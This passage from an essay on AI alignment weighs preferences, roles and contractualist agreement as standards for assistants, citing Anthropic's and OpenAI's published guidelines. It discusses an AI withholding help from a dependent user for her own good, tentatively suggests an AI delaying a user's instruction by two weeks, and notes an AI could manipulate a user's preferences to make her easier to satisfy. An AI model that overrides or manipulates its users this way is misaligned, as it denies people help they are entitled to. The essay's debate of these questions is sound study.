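Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the final standard for an AI, because the AI often needs some other standard to choose between them. When someone's preferences change because they have learned something, the AI can use the better-informed set. But when preferences change through drift, deliberate effort, or adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings, neither the old set nor the new one is better informed. Other people's expectations also shape a person's preferences, sometimes against that person's interests.

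Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to the AI's role for the missing standard. People already judge one another by role. A tutor who writes a pupil's essay is a bad tutor, even if the pupil is delighted, while a ghostwriter who writes a client's whole book may be an excellent one. The pupil and the client both want someone else to do their writing, so their preferences can't explain why we judge the tutor and the ghostwriter differently.

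For a general-purpose AI, the role is that of an assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest what a good one would do. It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference in one part of their life carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that their values can matter more than an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and it might refuse if asked to do the harm itself.

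This deals with malice more simply than a preference filter does. The assistant doesn't have to weigh the user's pleasure against the rival's pain, because hurting people on request isn't part of its job. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the assistant "might" refuse, and they leave the details for society to decide.

The ideal gives less guidance on dependence. An assistant who noticed that a user had stopped making her own decisions would probably tell her so and try to hand some back. If she insisted that she liked things as they were, respect for her autonomy would favour carrying on, but the aim of empowering her would favour doing less for her. Human roles don't settle the question either, because a general-purpose AI may be asked in one afternoon to fill roles that call for different kinds of help. A good personal assistant makes dozens of small decisions for an employer, but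 a physiotherapist who carried a patient everywhere would be failing at the job.

Traditional standards for a role can also be bad. Many households once thought the ideal servant obeyed without comment, and Hill's deferential wife may be what her neighbours call a good wife. Basing the objective on a role therefore only works if somebody can say which standards are acceptable, and to whom.

### Principles that people could accept

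Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people an AI affects should negotiate its standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that principles are right because people could agree to them. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling similarly propose that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. On these views, an AI's developers owe a justification to each person it affects, including people who don't share their idea of a good life.

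Justifying a rule to each person is very different from adding up everyone's gains. Suppose again that a victim would lose 100 points and each spectator would gain 1. The victim can object that he would lose 100 points if the spectacle were allowed, while each spectator can object only that she would miss out on 1 if it were banned. If people can't pool their objections, the victim's is the strongest, even if there are a million spectators. It is also stronger than the objection of someone who merely likes the noise, whose preference wouldn't be removed by a filter on malice.

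But comparing objections one at a time ignores how many people are affected, even when that seems to matter. It would favour a rule that saves one person from losing 100 over a rule that saves a thousand people from losing 99 each. Contractualists have long argued over how to count the number of people affected without letting many small gains outweigh one person's serious loss.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have practical reasons for preferring agreement. A single AI that satisfied all of humanity's preferences would face the same problem as a central planner, who can't gather and process enough information to run an economy. Nobody with a realistic chance of building such an AI would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Negotiated norms are less demanding because an AI has to follow a limited set of constraints rather than work out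 what eight billion people want. These arguments are strong against one AI that runs the world but weaker against millions of personal assistants that each satisfy one user, although those assistants also need norms to stop them from harming everyone else.

People might never agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that disagreement often does little damage. If an AI's work barely affects anyone else, people can each run their own AI as they like. Disagreement is dangerous mainly when one person's AI seriously harms others.

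That distinction separates the two test cases. The user's malice harms the rival, who can reasonably reject any rule that allows it. Most of the harm from the contented user's dependence falls on her, so other people have much less standing to object, and an agreement would probably allow it. The agreement could still protect her from the company that sells the AI. Even people who want an AI to look after them gain nothing when its makers deliberately make it hard to leave, so they would have little reason to reject a rule against doing so.

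Edelman and colleagues think such rules must apply to companies and markets as well as AI systems. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in the product, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Each step loses some of what the user cared about. A company could adopt a good principle about dependence and still reward its staff for every extra hour people spend with the AI.

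They also argue that people need to exchange reasons to reach agreement, and preference rankings leave those reasons out. Suppose one person wants AI companions to encourage users to see friends, and another wants them to stop nagging. Their rankings conflict. But if the first worries that people will stop keeping up friendships, and the second worries that a lonely person will feel judged, both might accept a companion that raises the subject once, kindly, and then drops it.

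### What developers have written down

The two best-known public statements of how a chatbot should behave mix all of these ideas. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, version of 27 October 2025) does a similar job for OpenAI's models, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the thinking behind it.

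Askell and colleagues first apply a reflective standard to reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user who needs some code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. They then add a standard based on interests, under which Claude should act differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't good for the person. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also show that it cares about the person having other support.

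These two standards can conflict. A contented user may endorse her dependence however long she reflects, even if the dependence is bad for her, and Askell and colleagues don't say in that passage which standard should take priority. They also don't specify what kind of reflection they mean. Joe Carlsmith, one of the lead authors, argued in 2021 that different ways of idealising a person can give different answers.

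OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It also revised the Model Spec to make explicit that models should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". The revision identifies something worth protecting, whether or not the user would endorse it. But it doesn't cover someone who has plenty of friends and can no longer make a decision without the AI.

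Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic, and suggest that it draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They write that people generally consider flattery and encouraging isolation corrosive, and moralising disrespectful. This amounts to a short objective list, taken from common opinion instead of a theory. OpenAI says it intends to train its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But it doesn't want a model to pursue humanity's good on its own initiative, and says the model should follow its instructions within limits OpenAI sets.

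Askell and colleagues are stricter about harm to other people. They compare Claude to a contractor who follows the clients' wishes but refuses to "violate safety codes that protect others". Claude must never help with a few extreme acts, including building weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever the argument for doing so, and must use judgment about the rest. For example, it should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. OpenAI similarly says its models must never help anyone cause "critical and high severity harms", including violence.

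Most people don't state their motives, so Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point to each of 999 harmless users, and the remaining user will use it to hurt someone. Answering is better by 499 points if the harm is 500, but refusing is better if the harm is 5,000. The AI doesn't have to identify the malicious user, which it would need to do to apply a preference filter. But an ordinary message that helps one user seriously harm a rival may easily pass this test, because so many other people have good reasons to send it.

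An AI that follows Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules could still help a man ruin a rival's career. Neither company's strictest prohibitions cover career sabotage. If he tells Claude that he wants the rival to suffer, that counts against helping him. But if he only asks for a firm letter of complaint to the rival's employer, he will probably get one. OpenAI also wants its models to assume good intentions. For example, it thinks a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first making the user justify the business ethically.

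Edelman and colleagues criticise this approach, which they call "values-as-text". A developer writes values in ordinary language and trusts the model to interpret them, then has to patch any vague principle that fails in a new situation. Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to rules because rules can't anticipate every case, and they admit that their document is probably unclear or even contradictory in places. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules, partly because the public can't debate where the limits lie if the only instruction is to be helpful and safe.

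Both companies also say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI has published a set of tests to measure the difference, and reports that newer models comply better. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because of the company's claims about alignment, although nobody had independently evaluated those claims.

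### Who decides for a user who disagrees

Refusing to help a man hurt his rival protects the rival, so it isn't paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare such limits to Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. The charge of paternalism does apply when the AI holds back from helping a contented, dependent user for her own good, because somebody has then decided that they know what is good for her better than she does.

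She has a strong case. She knows what her life was like before and what it is like now, while the developers know only what tends to happen to people like her. They also have a business to run. People who were confident they knew what was good for women once kept them out of universities. OpenAI raises a related worry that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

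One reply is to let users choose. OpenAI divides its rules into a small set that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. Askell and colleagues similarly let a user who only wants to vent turn off suggestions to seek professional help, if there are no signs of danger. They generally think Claude can voice concern about a risky decision but should respect a person's right to make it, even if it may harm them. Defaults help people who would otherwise drift into dependence, but people who are content to be dependent will switch them off.

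She might have set limits for herself earlier. Suppose that in January she tells the AI to make her draft difficult letters herself, and in June she tells it to stop requiring this. If the AI obeys immediately, the January instruction has little effect, but refusing would override what she wants now. The AI could instead wait two weeks and then do as she says, which gives some weight to both instructions and leaves the final decision with her.

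Another reply appeals to reversibility. A person can stop practising making decisions if she finds it pointless, but she may need years to recover her judgment once she has lost it, so an AI that isn't sure what is good for her should lean towards practice. OpenAI already wants models that carry out tasks for users to prefer reversible steps, and it is natural to extend that preference to changes in the user herself. But the argument justifies only restrictions that she can lift, and even then she can't get back the hours she spent on practice she didn't want.

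Askell and colleagues give a non-paternalistic reason for concern, which is that Claude talks to so many people that it could make a whole society depend too heavily on AI or think too much alike. If most voters took their moral judgments from the same few systems, a mistake in one would spread widely, and fewer people could notice it. Her dependence would then be partly other people's business. But one user adds almost nothing to this danger, so the danger is a better reason to regulate developers than to refuse her request.

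Public agreement could take the decision away from companies, but neither document comes close to that yet. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, though its own staff approve the final text. Anthropic consulted outside reviewers and kept control of the result. Even if the public did agree on a rule, the AI would still overrule a user who voted against it. A fair public process would address her objection to a company deciding how she lives, but not her objection to anyone else deciding for her.

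These replies support protections that impose little burden, are applied openly and can be cancelled. They don't support making a competent adult give up an arrangement that she understands and continues to choose. It is harder to decide what to do when there is good evidence that she no longer understands it. The objection is weaker in that case, because respecting her judgment depends on her still being able to judge the arrangement.

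### Whether preferences come back in

People who negotiate a standard will argue partly for what they want. If the result depends on bargaining, people with more to offer will get more of what they want, and those with nothing to offer may get very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this problem and suspect that a fair agreement requires people to recognise each other as reasonable as well as to benefit. Designers who rely on hypothetical agreement instead have to predict what people would accept under the right conditions, so they must say which conditions are right, just as they would when idealising preferences.

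Even a survey requires somebody to decide what to ask and whose answers matter before counting them. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say that they would enjoy an AI that could write copyrighted stories, but someone might enjoy such an AI and still think that nobody should build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sensibly suggest that copyright holders might get a veto, and that judgments about harmful language should give the most weight to the people it harms, who also tend to know most about its effects.

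Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want AI to use preferences, but as "proxies for our values" rather than as the target. A doctor who asks about a patient's pain uses the answer as evidence, so a drug that stopped the complaints but left the pain would be a failure. An AI whose goal is to satisfy preferences can succeed by making its user easier to satisfy. If her preferences are only evidence about what matters to her, changing them in this way makes the evidence unreliable and brings the AI no closer to its goal.

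Basing the objective on agreement also changes which preferences can influence the result. One person's wish to see a rival in pain gives the rival no reason to accept a rule that permits hurting him. Other people can accept someone's wish to be looked after without sharing it, because it requires much less of them. A feuding village is a harder case, because everyone there, including the next victim, may sincerely accept that honour requires a killing. A contractualist can say that the victim could reasonably reject the custom even though he doesn't, but this protects him by relying on a judgment about what is reasonable and disregarding his actual agreement.

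Designers could keep preferences out of the objective entirely by giving the AI a fixed account of a good life. If that account were wrong, users would be the first to find out, but an AI that gave no weight to what they wanted would have no reason to respond to their complaints.
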